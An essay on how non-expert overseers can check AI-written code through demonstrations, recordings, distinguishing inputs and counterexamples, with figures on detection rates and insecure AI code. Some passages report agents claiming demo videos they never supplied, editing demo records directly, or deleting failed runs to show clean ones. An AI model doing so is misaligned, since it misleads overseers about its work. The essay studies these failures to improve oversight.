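# Turning AI-written code, proofs and plans into forms that non-experts can check by eye

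## Judging an AI's output by looking at it

AI systems now produce code, mathematical proofs, data analyses and plans, and many of the people responsible for this work cannot read it. One response is to turn the work into something a person can look at or try out, such as a running demonstration, a diagram, a chart, a simulation or a short statement in plain words. It is still unclear whether people who judge the work this way catch more real flaws or only feel more confident.

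Suppose the manager of a physiotherapy clinic, who has never programmed, asks an AI system for an online booking system. The AI returns several thousand lines of code. The manager cannot judge the code but has to decide whether patients will start using the booking system on Monday. The manager opens the booking page, makes a few appointments, looks at the calendar, and then approves or rejects the system.

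The code here is the *output*, which is what the AI produced and somebody has to judge. The booking page, running with invented patients, is a *rendering*, meaning a picture, recording, simulation, runnable demonstration or plain restatement that lets a person judge the output. The *renderer*, which makes the rendering, can be a program, an AI model or a human being. In the clinic, it may well be the AI that wrote the code. The manager is the *overseer*, the person who decides whether to accept the output. The manager is also a *non-expert*, an overseer who could not judge the output in its original form. Whether someone is a non-expert depends on the output, so even a good programmer is a non-expert when the output is a proof in algebraic geometry.

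The manager's position is becoming common. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of over 15,000 professional developers, conducted between May and July 2026. They said AI agents had fully written about 47% of their code for work in the previous month, though this figure is rough because it averages the midpoints of self-reported ranges. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google put the AI-written share of their new code at 75% or more. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Many experts can read the code, as Selsam can, but now judge it much as the clinic manager does.

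Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, watched more than eight hours of recorded sessions in which programmers told an AI what they wanted and barely touched the code themselves. The programmers judged the results by scanning the code quickly and trying out the application, but they relied on their expertise to do so. Everyone in the sample could program, so the study provides little evidence of how well a manager who can't would do.

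Researchers in AI safety call the general problem *scalable oversight*. Dario Amodei and colleagues described it in 2016 as making good use of limited human oversight when training AI, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. Much of the research is about producing training signals. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that once a system is in use, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

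Some would say that the manager should not be deciding at all. Bodkin and colleagues hold that approval without comprehension is meaningless, and they want the people responsible for AI research to explain it to independent auditors without help from an AI. That seems fair to ask of a research team, but the clinic would have to hire a programmer or do without the software. Using renderings requires less understanding. The hope is that people can catch the flaws that matter without understanding the work itself, as a diner who cannot cook can still send back a burnt steak. But the diner cannot taste salmonella, and the usefulness of renderings depends largely on how many flaws are similarly hard to detect.

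### From intent to verdict

The manager has an intent, the AI produces an output, the output is rendered in a form the manager can check by eye, and the manager reaches a verdict. Any of these steps can go wrong.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. In the paper's example, a user asks for duplicates to be removed from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that occurs twice and return 1, 3, 4. Both are fair readings, and an AI will pick one and write tidy code for it. A *specification*, a precise statement of what the program should do, would make clear which reading is meant, but Lahiri notes that only the user can say whether the specification is right. The clinic manager has probably never written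 one. "Patients can cancel up to a day ahead" could mean a 24-hour cutoff or a midnight cutoff, and the manager may not notice the ambiguity until a patient complains.

Turning an output into a rendering can introduce errors or leave things out. A rendering is *faithful* if it shows only what is true of the output. If the AI draws a picture of a calendar without running the booking code, the picture may not be faithful. *Coverage* is the share of the output's behaviour or content that the rendering shows. Even a faithful demonstration covers very little of the code's behaviour if it includes only three bookings.

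Now take a single flaw in the code. For the manager to catch it by looking, three things have to hold.

- The flaw leaves a mark in this kind of rendering. If the system stores patients' health notes unencrypted, no booking page or calendar will look any different for it.
- The manager gets to see the marked part. If two patients press "confirm" at the same moment and both get the ten o'clock slot, the calendar will show it, but only in a demonstration where two patients do that.
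- The manager recognises the mark as wrong. Two names in one slot will strike most clinic managers at once. A reminder that goes out an hour late after the clocks change might not.

Write *a* for the chance that the flaw leaves a mark, *b* for the chance that the overseer gets to see the marked part if there is one, and *c* for the chance that the overseer recognises it on seeing it. Then

P(caught) = a × b × c.

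A simple calculation, using invented figures and not taken from the literature, shows where flaws get lost. Suppose 80% of flaws leave a visible mark, the demonstration includes half of those marks, and the manager recognises 70% of the marks included. None of these rates sounds alarming, but together they mean the manager catches only 28% of flaws (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7) and misses nearly three in four. Training the manager to recognise every mark in the demonstration would raise the share caught to only 40%. Showing every mark to the same untrained manager would raise it to 56% if the manager stayed attentive through a much longer demonstration, which I would not count on.

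*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list in a general framework for human oversight: the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. Its "availability" covers both *a* and *b*, which seem worth separating because they have different remedies. If the demonstration skipped the case that would reveal the flaw, choosing better cases will help, but if the flaw would not show on any screen, the overseer needs a different kind of rendering.

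Their split between detecting and interpreting, by contrast, divides *c* into two parts, and research on X-rays suggests that errors occur in both. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes a study that tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. Of the nodules they missed, the clinicians had never looked at about 30%. They had looked briefly at another 25%, and had looked at the remaining 45% for a long time or repeatedly without reporting them. All of these misses belong to *c*, because the viewers were clinicians and the nodules were in the images.

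People are also bad at remembering what they have checked. In another experiment that Wu and Wolfe review, viewers searched a photograph of a scene for three seconds and then tried to mark where they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. Checking a booking system for half an hour is a different task, but the result is a reason for caution when a manager reports having checked everything.

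### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Experimenters can observe overseers' verdicts, but not *a*, *b* and *c* directly. They summarise the verdicts with two numbers. The *detection rate* is the share of flawed outputs that overseers reject, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that they reject. To compute either, experimenters have to know which outputs are flawed, so many studies use planted flaws, which are errors that the experimenters insert on purpose.

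It is tempting to report a single figure for accuracy instead, the share of verdicts that were right. This goes badly wrong when flaws are uncommon. If 5 outputs in 100 are flawed, an overseer who approves everything without looking is right 95% of the time and catches nothing. Worse, an overseer who does real work can score lower. Here are four overseers, each judging 1,000 outputs of which 50 are flawed:

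| Overseer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Looks carefully | 70% | 10% | 89% |
| Looks carefully, more suspicious | 90% | 30% | 71% |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 5% |

The careful overseer catches 35 of the 50 flawed outputs and turns away 95 sound ones, and ranks below the one who never looked.

The detection rate isn't enough by itself either. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) uses the last row to show that, without a limit on false alarms or a penalty for them, rejecting everything would detect every error. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) puts it, a test that counts only the errors people catch rewards suspicion.

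Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people tell a signal from noise, offers a way to separate suspicion from skill, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate AI outputs. Its measure of skill is called sensitivity:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(detection rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve. For the careful overseer this gives 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. For the more suspicious one it gives 1.28 + 0.52, which is the same. The two are equally good at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, and differ only in how much evidence they want before they reject. So if a new kind of diagram moves people from the second row of the table to the third, it has made them warier without helping them see. That might still be worth having, in a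 setting where a missed flaw costs far more than a needless rejection.

An overseer can also be right by luck. If the manager catches 28% of flawed systems by spotting the flaw, and rejects 10% of the other flawed systems out of general unease, the detection rate is about 35%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which the overseers are themselves language models, accounts for this by recording whether an overseer who rejects an answer names the criterion it actually violated. Studies of human overseers could do the same.

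Rarity can also make overseers miss a larger share of flaws. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. Making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30 or 40%. Their ability to distinguish images with a target from those without hardly changes, but they mostly become readier to answer that nothing is there. Laboratory studies typically put a target in half of the images, so a detection rate from a study where half the outputs are flawed may well overstate the share of flaws the same people would catch if only 5 in 100 outputs were flawed. How far this applies to the manager is uncertain, since in several of the experiments the effect appeared only when searchers learned whether their answers had been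 right, and a manager may not learn this for months.

### Why a picture can help at all

A faithful rendering adds no information to an AI's output, but it can make the output easier to judge by saving the reader work. Larkin and Simon (1987) make this argument about diagrams in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. They call two representations informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. A text and a diagram can be informationally equivalent without being computationally equivalent.

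Diagrams save effort partly by reducing search. Text presents facts in sequence, so a reader who needs several at once has to search for each one. A diagram organizes facts by location, so related facts can be next to each other. In one geometry problem, applying a typical rule requires about ten facts from a list of 48. Finding each fact takes 24 checks on average, or about 240 in total. On the diagram, the same ten facts are at one or two locations, so finding them takes only 24 or 48 checks.

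Larkin and Simon think the larger saving of effort is in recognition. A column of coordinates and a plotted curve can hold the same numbers, but a peak or a sudden jump is easy to see only on the plot. A drawing of two parallel lines crossed by a third shows eight angles that the text never mentioned. A reader without the drawing would have to infer each angle, while a reader with it sees them with what Larkin and Simon take to be almost no effort. The four properly geometric steps of the proof are the same either way. These findings come from counting steps in formal models of problem solving, not from timing people, so they explain how a diagram could help but not how much a given one does.

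Larkin and Simon conclude that diagrams are useful only to people who already know how to make the right inferences from them, and they suspect this is why physics students so often refuse to draw any. In chess, a strong player sees an open file, a clear column running toward the opponent's side, where a beginner sees only some empty squares. Expertise also helps radiologists search scans. In one study that Wu and Wolfe cite, they searched on average only 26% of the lung tissue in a scan, but that part contained 75% of the nodules.

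A drawing may not put the right facts next to each other, since that depends on the renderer. An AI could give the clinic manager an accurate diagram of the booking system's database. A programmer might see at a glance that nothing in it stops two appointments from sharing a slot, but the manager would see only boxes and arrows. If the AI showed a calendar with two names at ten o'clock instead, the manager would have the expertise to spot the problem.

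## Demonstrations and recordings of running software

The most direct way to show the manager a calendar with two names at ten o'clock is to run the booking system and have two patients book that time. The running code produces the calendar, so nobody has to translate the code for the manager. Until recently, a person had to start the software and click through it. Coding agents, which are AI systems that operate a computer as well as write code, can now do this and provide a record of what happened.

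### How an agent demonstrates its work

Simon Willison, a developer who has agents write most of his published code, released two small tools in February 2026 that agents can use to demonstrate their software. In *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built*, he says he never trusts a feature until he has watched it run, even if it passes its automated tests.

Showboat assembles a document one command at a time. To demonstrate the clinic's booking system, an agent would use it roughly as follows:

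1. `showboat init` creates the document and gives it a title.
2. `showboat note` adds a sentence of the agent's own, such as "Next, a patient cancels an appointment."
3. `showboat exec` runs a command that the agent supplies, and writes both the command and the computer's response into the document.
4. `showboat image` runs a command that produces a picture, often a screenshot, and copies the picture into the document.

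The agent writes the notes, so they are only its claims. The text under each command should be better evidence, because Showboat copies it from the computer's response. Showboat's `pop` command removes the latest section if something has gone wrong, and its `verify` command reruns the whole document to check whether anything has changed.

Rodney lets the agent operate a Chrome browser through similar commands, which open a page, click a button or save a screenshot. With both tools, the agent could give the manager an illustrated account of a booking, from the empty form to the name on the calendar. The manager would only need to tell the agent to read Showboat's help text and make a demonstration.

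In June 2026, Willison added video. *Have your agent record video demos of its work with shot-scraper video* (2026) describes a command that takes a storyboard, which is a file listing the pages to open, buttons to click, text to type and pauses to make. The agent writes the storyboard, and the tool follows it in a browser and records the screen. In Willison's example, GPT-5.5 wrote a storyboard for a new feature of Datasette, his software for exploring and publishing data. The video shows the browser adding three pasted rows to an existing table, then creating a new table from three more.

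Commercial products do much the same. Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* announces agents that each work on their own virtual machine and attach videos, screenshots and logs to the changes they propose. Cursor suggests that reviewers look at these before reading the code, and lets them take over the agent's remote desktop to try the software themselves. According to Anthropic's listing for a May 2026 conference talk, *Giving coding agents their own computers*, such agents produced more than 30% of the changes Cursor merged into its own code.

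Cursor's agents do not always supply recordings. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor iOS doesn’t create demo videos*, the agents sometimes skip the demonstration and are more likely to make one when the user asks. In another thread, *Cursor cloud agents do not post their screenshots or videos to PR*, a user reports that agents announced a video or screenshot but never supplied it.

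### Evidence from people who saw code run

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website of the same name where people run AI-written code before judging it. A visitor asks for a program, and two anonymous models each write one. The site runs both and shows the results side by side once both are ready, so that a faster model gets no advantage. The visitor can click around in the results or edit the code, and then votes for one program, for a tie or for "both bad". In five months the site logged about 14,000 conversations. The researchers kept 4,731 votes, all from conversations in which the code had run and the visitor had made at least two requests.

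Zhuo and colleagues argue that people need to see code run to judge it reliably. They give a persuasive example of two photo galleries whose code looks equally plausible, though one is much better on the screen. But their comparison with and without running the code used AI models as judges, and measured how often each model agreed with the human vote. They did not have a second group of people vote from the code alone.

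With logs and screenshots from the running programs, 13 of the 15 models agreed more often with the human voters. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. Two models got worse, one of them falling from 57.3% to 46.8%. People had voted after seeing the programs run, so I think this mainly shows that many of their reasons were visible on the screen. It doesn't show whether those reasons were good. If most voters preferred the prettier of two booking systems, a judge that agreed with them would score well even if that system lost appointments.

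In an older and much smaller experiment, *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared two groups of programmers, 17 people in all and mostly students. Everyone used an editor that offered five AI suggestions for each of two tasks. Eight of them had live programming, meaning the editor ran the code continuously and showed the values of the variables beside each line. The other nine could press a button to run the code, and saw only what it printed.

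One task was to find the most frequent pair of letters in a text, breaking ties by alphabetical order. All five suggestions were wrong. Three people without live values accepted a suggestion that ignored the tie rule. One of them never ran the code. The other two ran it on the supplied text, which contained a tie, but missed the problem because the program printed a single plausible answer. Five of the eight people with live values noticed the tie in the counts shown beside the code. The flaw barely showed in the printed answer but was obvious in the counts, so the live display raised *a*, the chance that a flaw leaves a visible mark, without any extra tests.

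On the other task, three people without live values ran out of time before they could tell which suggestions were right. So all six failures were in the group without live values, but the groups were so small that the difference on either task could easily be due to chance (p = 0.206).

Ferdowsi and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were that the code was correct for the inputs they had seen. On the letter-pair task, the typical participant without live values strongly agreed that it was, while the typical participant with live values agreed. This difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.097), but it is at least in the right direction, since the people who saw more were less sure. However, everyone in the study could program, and BigCodeArena advertised in open-source communities. The clinic manager would get little from a table of counts beside a line of Python,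 and neither study measured how many flaws someone like the manager would catch from a demonstration.

### What a few runs leave out

A demonstration usually contains a handful of runs, and many faults appear only for some inputs. If a fault affects a share *p* of inputs, and each run uses an input picked at random, the chance of seeing the fault at least once in *n* runs is

P(seen) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

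| Share of inputs affected | Seen in 3 runs | Seen in 20 runs | Seen in 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 27% | 88% | over 99% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 18% | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 2% | 10% | 2,995 |

Suppose the booking system loses 1 booking in 1,000. A recording of 20 random bookings would have about a 2% chance of showing the fault. A 95% chance would require about 3,000 bookings, which is more than eight hours of video at ten seconds each. A clinic that takes 200 bookings a week would lose one about every five weeks.

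A demonstration with no failures can also miss a common fault. If a booking system lost 14% of bookings, 20 random ones would still all go through about 5% of the time.

Real demonstrations use chosen inputs rather than random ones. An agent will probably show an ordinary booking, which makes unusual faults even less likely to appear. A well-chosen input, though, can reveal as much as thousands of random ones. A computer can make 3,000 bookings without anyone watching, but then it needs a way to tell good results from bad ones, and the manager is no longer checking by eye.

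Even when a run triggers a fault, the screen may not show it. *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* (2026) describes an exercise with a small form for saving notes. One deliberately faulty version displays "Saved N001" but stores the note as N002. Another displays the same message but stores nothing. A screenshot would look correct in both cases, so the exercise also compares the stored record with the expected one, after saving and again after reloading the page. In another version, the right record is in storage, but an overlay covers the Submit button so nobody can press it. A screenshot clearly shows this fault, which a check of the stored data would miss.

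Willison's July 2026 newsletter describes a more serious example from sqlite-utils, his software library for working with databases. One of its commands for deleting rows never made the deletion permanent. A demonstration that deleted a row and then listed the table would have looked fine. But after a program closed and reopened the database, the deleted row was back, and a row and a table added after the deletion were gone. Claude Fable found the bug by reviewing the code shortly before the planned release. Willison had not run into it himself.

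Timing can be just as hard to see. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines a password check that an agent wrote for Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. For some accounts, such as those without a usable password, the agent's code refused the login at once. An attacker can measure the difference in response times to find out which usernames exist. The secure version does some dummy work first, so every refusal takes about the same time. Someone watching a demonstration would see the same refusal from both versions.

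### Software that works but is insecure

The password check comes from SusVibes, a set of 186 programming tasks that Zhao and colleagues built from real open-source projects. In each task, an agent has to add a feature that a human programmer had written with a security hole. The request describes only what the feature should do. Functional tests check whether the feature works, and security tests check whether it is secure. The agent that did best on the functional tests, running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57.0% of tasks, but working and secure code for only 11.8%.

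Newer models do better. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives results from September 2026 on an extended version of SusVibes. Haynes writes for Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code and so has an interest in alarming figures, but the results continue the pattern that Zhao and colleagues found. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 450 tasks built from 150 other vulnerabilities. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of their solutions worked, and between 16.4% and 25.1% both worked and were secure.

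| Source | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working code that is insecure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Haynes | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Haynes | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |

The last column matters most for demonstrations. It gives the share of accepted code that would contain a known type of vulnerability if an overseer accepted whatever works. Haynes estimates the cost of reviewing such code. Of 156 working solutions by Fable 5.1, 67 were secure, and someone has to read all 156 to find out which. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, the human labour would cost about $7,800, compared with $672 for the computing.

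Such code can be convincing. In one case from Wu and colleagues, Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, rebuilt a feature for importing data from an archive. It wrote its own test with 33 checks, fixed a bug along the way, and passed all 14 of the benchmark's functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because an uploaded file could make the program create objects of the uploader's choosing, a well-known way to attack a system.

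These rates don't apply to ordinary requests, since the researchers picked tasks where security was known to be a problem. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked at finished applications instead. They sampled 200 publicly running web applications written almost entirely by AI agents, used other AI agents to audit the code, and reviewed the surviving findings by hand. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, about two thirds of them of high or critical severity, and 91% of the applications had at least one. One application, a healthcare provider's platform similar to the clinic's booking system, exposed a large volume of customer information.

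Asking models for secure code helps. Wu and colleagues reran four models with one extra sentence telling them to avoid plausible vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained more than 15 percentage points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one. The reminder did little for flaws in which a program reveals data it should withhold. To avoid those, a model has to work out who should be allowed to see which data, and the request usually omits this.

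The manager knows who should see what at the clinic, and would immediately recognise the problem if a demonstration showed a user logged in as one patient opening another patient's appointment. A flaw like this can be easy to see, but it gets missed because nobody thinks to demonstrate a break-in. The security tests in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* are in effect such demonstrations, because each one attacks the running program and observes what happens. A recording of an attack on the timing leak in the password check would need to include a chart of response times, and someone would have to explain the chart to the manager.

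### Whether the recorded run took place

So far I have assumed that the recording is genuine, but it may not be. Showboat's document is an ordinary text file, and Willison has seen agents edit it directly instead of going through the tool, so the output it shows may not have come from running the software. The manager can't tell a "Booking confirmed" that the agent typed in from one that came from the booking system.

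The manager needs provenance, a trustworthy record of where the output came from. The obvious remedy is to have a separate program make the recording instead of the agent. The agent would submit its code and a list of commands, and the program would run the commands on another machine and store the results somewhere the agent can't write to. Wu and colleagues already grade agents this way. When an agent finishes, they copy only the code it was allowed to change into a fresh environment, rebuild the project there and run tests that the agent has never seen. A service could use the same method to produce demonstrations for the clinic, though somebody would have to set it up.

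An option that takes less work is to re-run the agent's document and compare the outputs, as Showboat's `verify` command does. Willison is "not entirely convinced" by its design and doesn't say why. One difficulty is that outputs can change even when the agent recorded them honestly. A command in his sample document fetches a project's current description from the website GitHub, so `verify` would report a difference as soon as somebody edited that description. The time of day or a randomly generated booking number would also cause a false alarm. Another difficulty is that some commands have effects outside the document. Re-running a demonstration of appointment reminders, for example, could send every patient a second reminder.

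Neither remedy controls what the agent chooses to record. An agent could submit a command that only prints "All bookings saved", and a tamper-proof recorder would capture the same message every time the command was run. A programmer reading the document would notice, but the manager, who can't read the commands, probably wouldn't.

The agent may also choose which runs to keep. Showboat's `pop` command is useful for removing trivial errors, such as a mistyped address, but it can also hide real faults. Suppose the booking system fails 30% of the time. An agent that makes up to three attempts and deletes the failures will end up with a clean run 97% of the time, and the manager will see only the successful booking. An agent could do this just to tidy up, without intending to deceive, though training that rewards AI for convincing demonstrations could make the problem worse. A recorder that kept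 every attempt would solve the problem but make the document longer and messier.

The conditions of a run also limit what a viewer can learn from its recording. The storyboard for Willison's Datasette video replaces the browser's clipboard with a stand-in, presumably because automated browsers often restrict access to the real one. When "Copied" appears on the screen, the text has gone to the stand-in. The shortcut is reasonable and Willison publishes the whole storyboard, but the video would look the same if copying failed in every ordinary browser.

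It would help if someone other than the agent decided what to demonstrate. The note-form exercise in *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* fixes the expected result before the agent writes any code, though its author concedes that the same agent still writes both the code and its tests. The manager could go further and write a few scenes in plain words, such as "Two patients try to book ten o'clock, and the second is turned away", then ask to see each one. With a product like Cursor's, the manager could also take over the agent's desktop and act out the scenes. Nobody could have faked that output in advance by editing a text file, but the manager would still be using a machine that the agent had set up, including its data and stand-ins.

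## Choosing examples that separate right from wrong programs

A demonstration has room for only a few cases, so choosing them well matters a great deal. The clinic manager can write scenes in plain words, but only for situations that come to mind. Software can find other cases without knowing what the manager wants, by running several versions of a program and looking for an input on which they produce different outputs.

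Programs for the two readings of Lahiri's request to "remove duplicates" both return 1, 2, 3 when given 1, 2, 3, so a demonstration with that list would not help anyone choose between them. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other returns 1, 3, 4. The second input is a *distinguishing input*, one on which two candidate programs give different results. Someone who has never read code can look at the two results and point to the one they meant.

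A distinguishing input raises *b*, the chance that the overseer gets to see a flaw's mark. Ordinary tests often lack such an input. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, built 40 small programming tasks, each with one question left open and two finished programs that answered it differently. Three AI models wrote 600 sets of tests from the task descriptions. In 42.7% of the sets, no test told the two programs apart.

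### Turning disagreements into questions

TiCoder, a research tool developed largely at Microsoft, turns distinguishing inputs into yes-or-no questions. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe the procedure:

1. The user describes a function in plain words.
2. An AI model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests. Each test pairs an input with an expected result.
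3. The computer runs every test on every candidate and records which candidates pass.
4. TiCoder picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly, and asks the user whether the expected result is right. The user can also answer that the request doesn't cover such an input.
5. After a yes, TiCoder discards the candidates that fail the test. After a no, it discards the ones that pass.
6. It repeats the last two steps until it runs out of useful tests or reaches a set number of questions, then shows the surviving programs and the approved tests.

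For the clinic, one question might be whether a patient can cancel a 3 p.m. Tuesday appointment at 5 p.m. on Monday. A program with a 24-hour cutoff would reject the cancellation, while one with a midnight cutoff would allow it. The manager can answer at once, even without having noticed that "up to a day ahead" was ambiguous.

TiCoder prefers even splits because they guarantee progress. Suppose there are eight candidates, each equally likely to be the one the user wants. If four pass a test and four fail, either answer removes four. If seven pass and one fails, the likely answer removes only one. Information theory measures the difference in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the candidates. If a share *p* of equally likely candidates pass, the expected information from a reliable answer is

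I = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Candidates that pass and fail | Expected information | Candidates left on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 4 | 1 bit | 4 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.95 bits | 4.25 |
| 6 and 2 | 0.81 bits | 5 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.54 bits | 6.25 |
| 8 and 0 | 0 bits | 8 |

Three yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one of eight candidate programs if each question splits the remaining candidates in half. Asking about one candidate at a time could take seven questions.

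A test that splits the candidates evenly can still be a poor question. For a function that calculates the share of zeros in a list, TiCoder's top-ranked test used an empty list. Of 80 candidate programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The intended program crashed too, so the right answer was that the request didn't cover empty lists, and that answer eliminated no candidates.

The calculation also assumes that people answer correctly. If a user is right only 85% of the time, a question that splits the programs evenly yields 0.39 bits, which is less than a reliable answer to one that splits them seven to one. An easy question can therefore provide more information than a harder one with a more even split.

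*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) describes APEL, a system for checking programs that look things up in a database. APEL searches for an invented database that is informative but has at most 30 records, so that a person can work out the right result. If a candidate program's result differs from the user's answer, APEL lowers that program's probability rather than discarding it, so one wrong answer doesn't eliminate the right program. For example, if two candidates start out equally likely and the user's answers are 85% reliable, one answer would raise the favoured candidate's probability to 85%, and a second, independent answer in its favour would raise it to 97%.

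### How well people answer

The first TiCoder paper, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), used simulated users and left a study of real ones for later. Fakhoury and colleagues then tested 15 programmers. The study's table lists six from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri calls them professional developers. On each of three tasks, participants had to find the correct program, if there was one, among those written by AI. Without TiCoder, they saw five programs, four of them wrong. With it, they first judged two tests, and the tool removed the programs that contradicted their answers.

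The programmers judged programs better with TiCoder's yes-or-no questions, getting 84% of tasks right compared with 40% without TiCoder. Their average confidence also rose, from 13.5 to 15.9 on a 20-point scale, but that difference could be due to chance.

But participants who answered both questions correctly still had three or four programs left, and they had to choose among them by reading the code or running it. The clinic manager could have answered the two questions but would have struggled with that last step. The researchers had also picked tests they knew would remove at least one wrong program.

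In another version of TiCoder, users supplied the expected result themselves. They got 64% of tasks right, which was not reliably better than having no help. One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed result agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the result wrote 3.

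People may find it easy to agree with a proposed result even when it is wrong. Fakhoury and colleagues concede that people might not have objected if the tool had proposed 3. On a different task, however, both proposed results were wrong and everyone rejected them. In either version, a user's wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program.

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also found that people do better when they choose an answer than when they produce one. Its tool, Socrates, asks multiple-choice questions about a program's general behaviour. For example, it might ask whether a program given a table with several rows for the same user should return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. Eighteen computer science students answered 88.5% of such questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when an older method asked them to write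 out or mark up the result for a particular input. The gap was widest for image tasks, where students had to inspect photographs and often misidentified or overlooked objects.

Socrates constructs its questions in formal logic, and an AI model then translates them into English. If the translation is wrong, a user who answers honestly could pick the wrong program. Barnaby and colleagues consider this risk negligible for their small logical vocabulary, but it would be harder to dismiss for an entire booking system.

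Zhong and colleagues provide the best evidence about people like the manager. They recruited 11 university students who were not studying computer science and had never used SQL, the standard language for database queries. After watching a 12-minute tutorial, the students helped find the right SQL program for each of 240 English questions. Codex, an AI model, had written up to 16 candidates for each question. The students saw an invented database, eight records long on average, and picked the correct result from a short list.

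One of the questions asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A plausible but wrong program finds the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returns the names in both lists. The error is hard to spot in the code, even for an expert. APEL can expose it with a tiny database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The wrong program returns "Alice", and anyone can see that neither Alice has both.

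Codex's first choice was correct for 59% of the questions. With the students' answers, APEL chose a correct program for 75%, the same share as the database experts who originally wrote programs for these questions. The students read no code, and only 72% of their individual answers were right. However, APEL combined answers from about 2.5 students per question, which a clinic with one manager couldn't do. The result may also slightly overstate APEL's accuracy, because two of the researchers used APEL itself to establish which programs were correct.

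A quarter of the chosen programs were still wrong. For 12% of the questions, Codex produced no correct candidate, so even careful answers could not have led to a correct choice.

### Cases that break a rule

If someone has written down a rule that the program must obey, software can look for trouble without a second program to compare. A model checker is a tool that systematically explores the states a system can reach. Given the rule "no slot ever belongs to two patients", it tries different orders of events until one breaks the rule or it runs out of orders to try. It then returns the offending sequence as a *counterexample*, a concrete case in which an output breaks its specification. For the booking system, this might be:

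1. Ann opens the ten o'clock slot, which is free.
2. Ben opens the same slot, which is still free.
3. Ann confirms.
4. Ben confirms, and the slot now belongs to both.

The manager can follow this without knowing how the checker found it, and might reply that two patients may share a slot in a group class. In that case, the rule needs correcting rather than the program. Model checkers usually work on a simplified description of a system, though, so a clean result doesn't rule out errors that the description leaves out or that lie beyond the limits set on the search.

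Alloy, a language for describing how the parts of a system may be related, comes with a similar tool. It searches all the arrangements up to a chosen size for examples, called instances, that satisfy or violate a specification, and draws them as diagrams. Cunha and Macedo (2025) note in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* that people who know the subject can point out errors in the specification from these diagrams.

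They give the example of the rule "only students can be enrolled in courses." Their own students, trying to write it in Alloy, most often wrote that no professor is enrolled in a course. The two rules sound alike, but in this system a person can be a professor, a student, both or neither. A drawing of an enrolled student who isn't a professor satisfies both rules, and one of an enrolled professor who isn't a student violates both. To separate the rules, a drawing has to show an enrolled person who is both a professor and a student, or neither.

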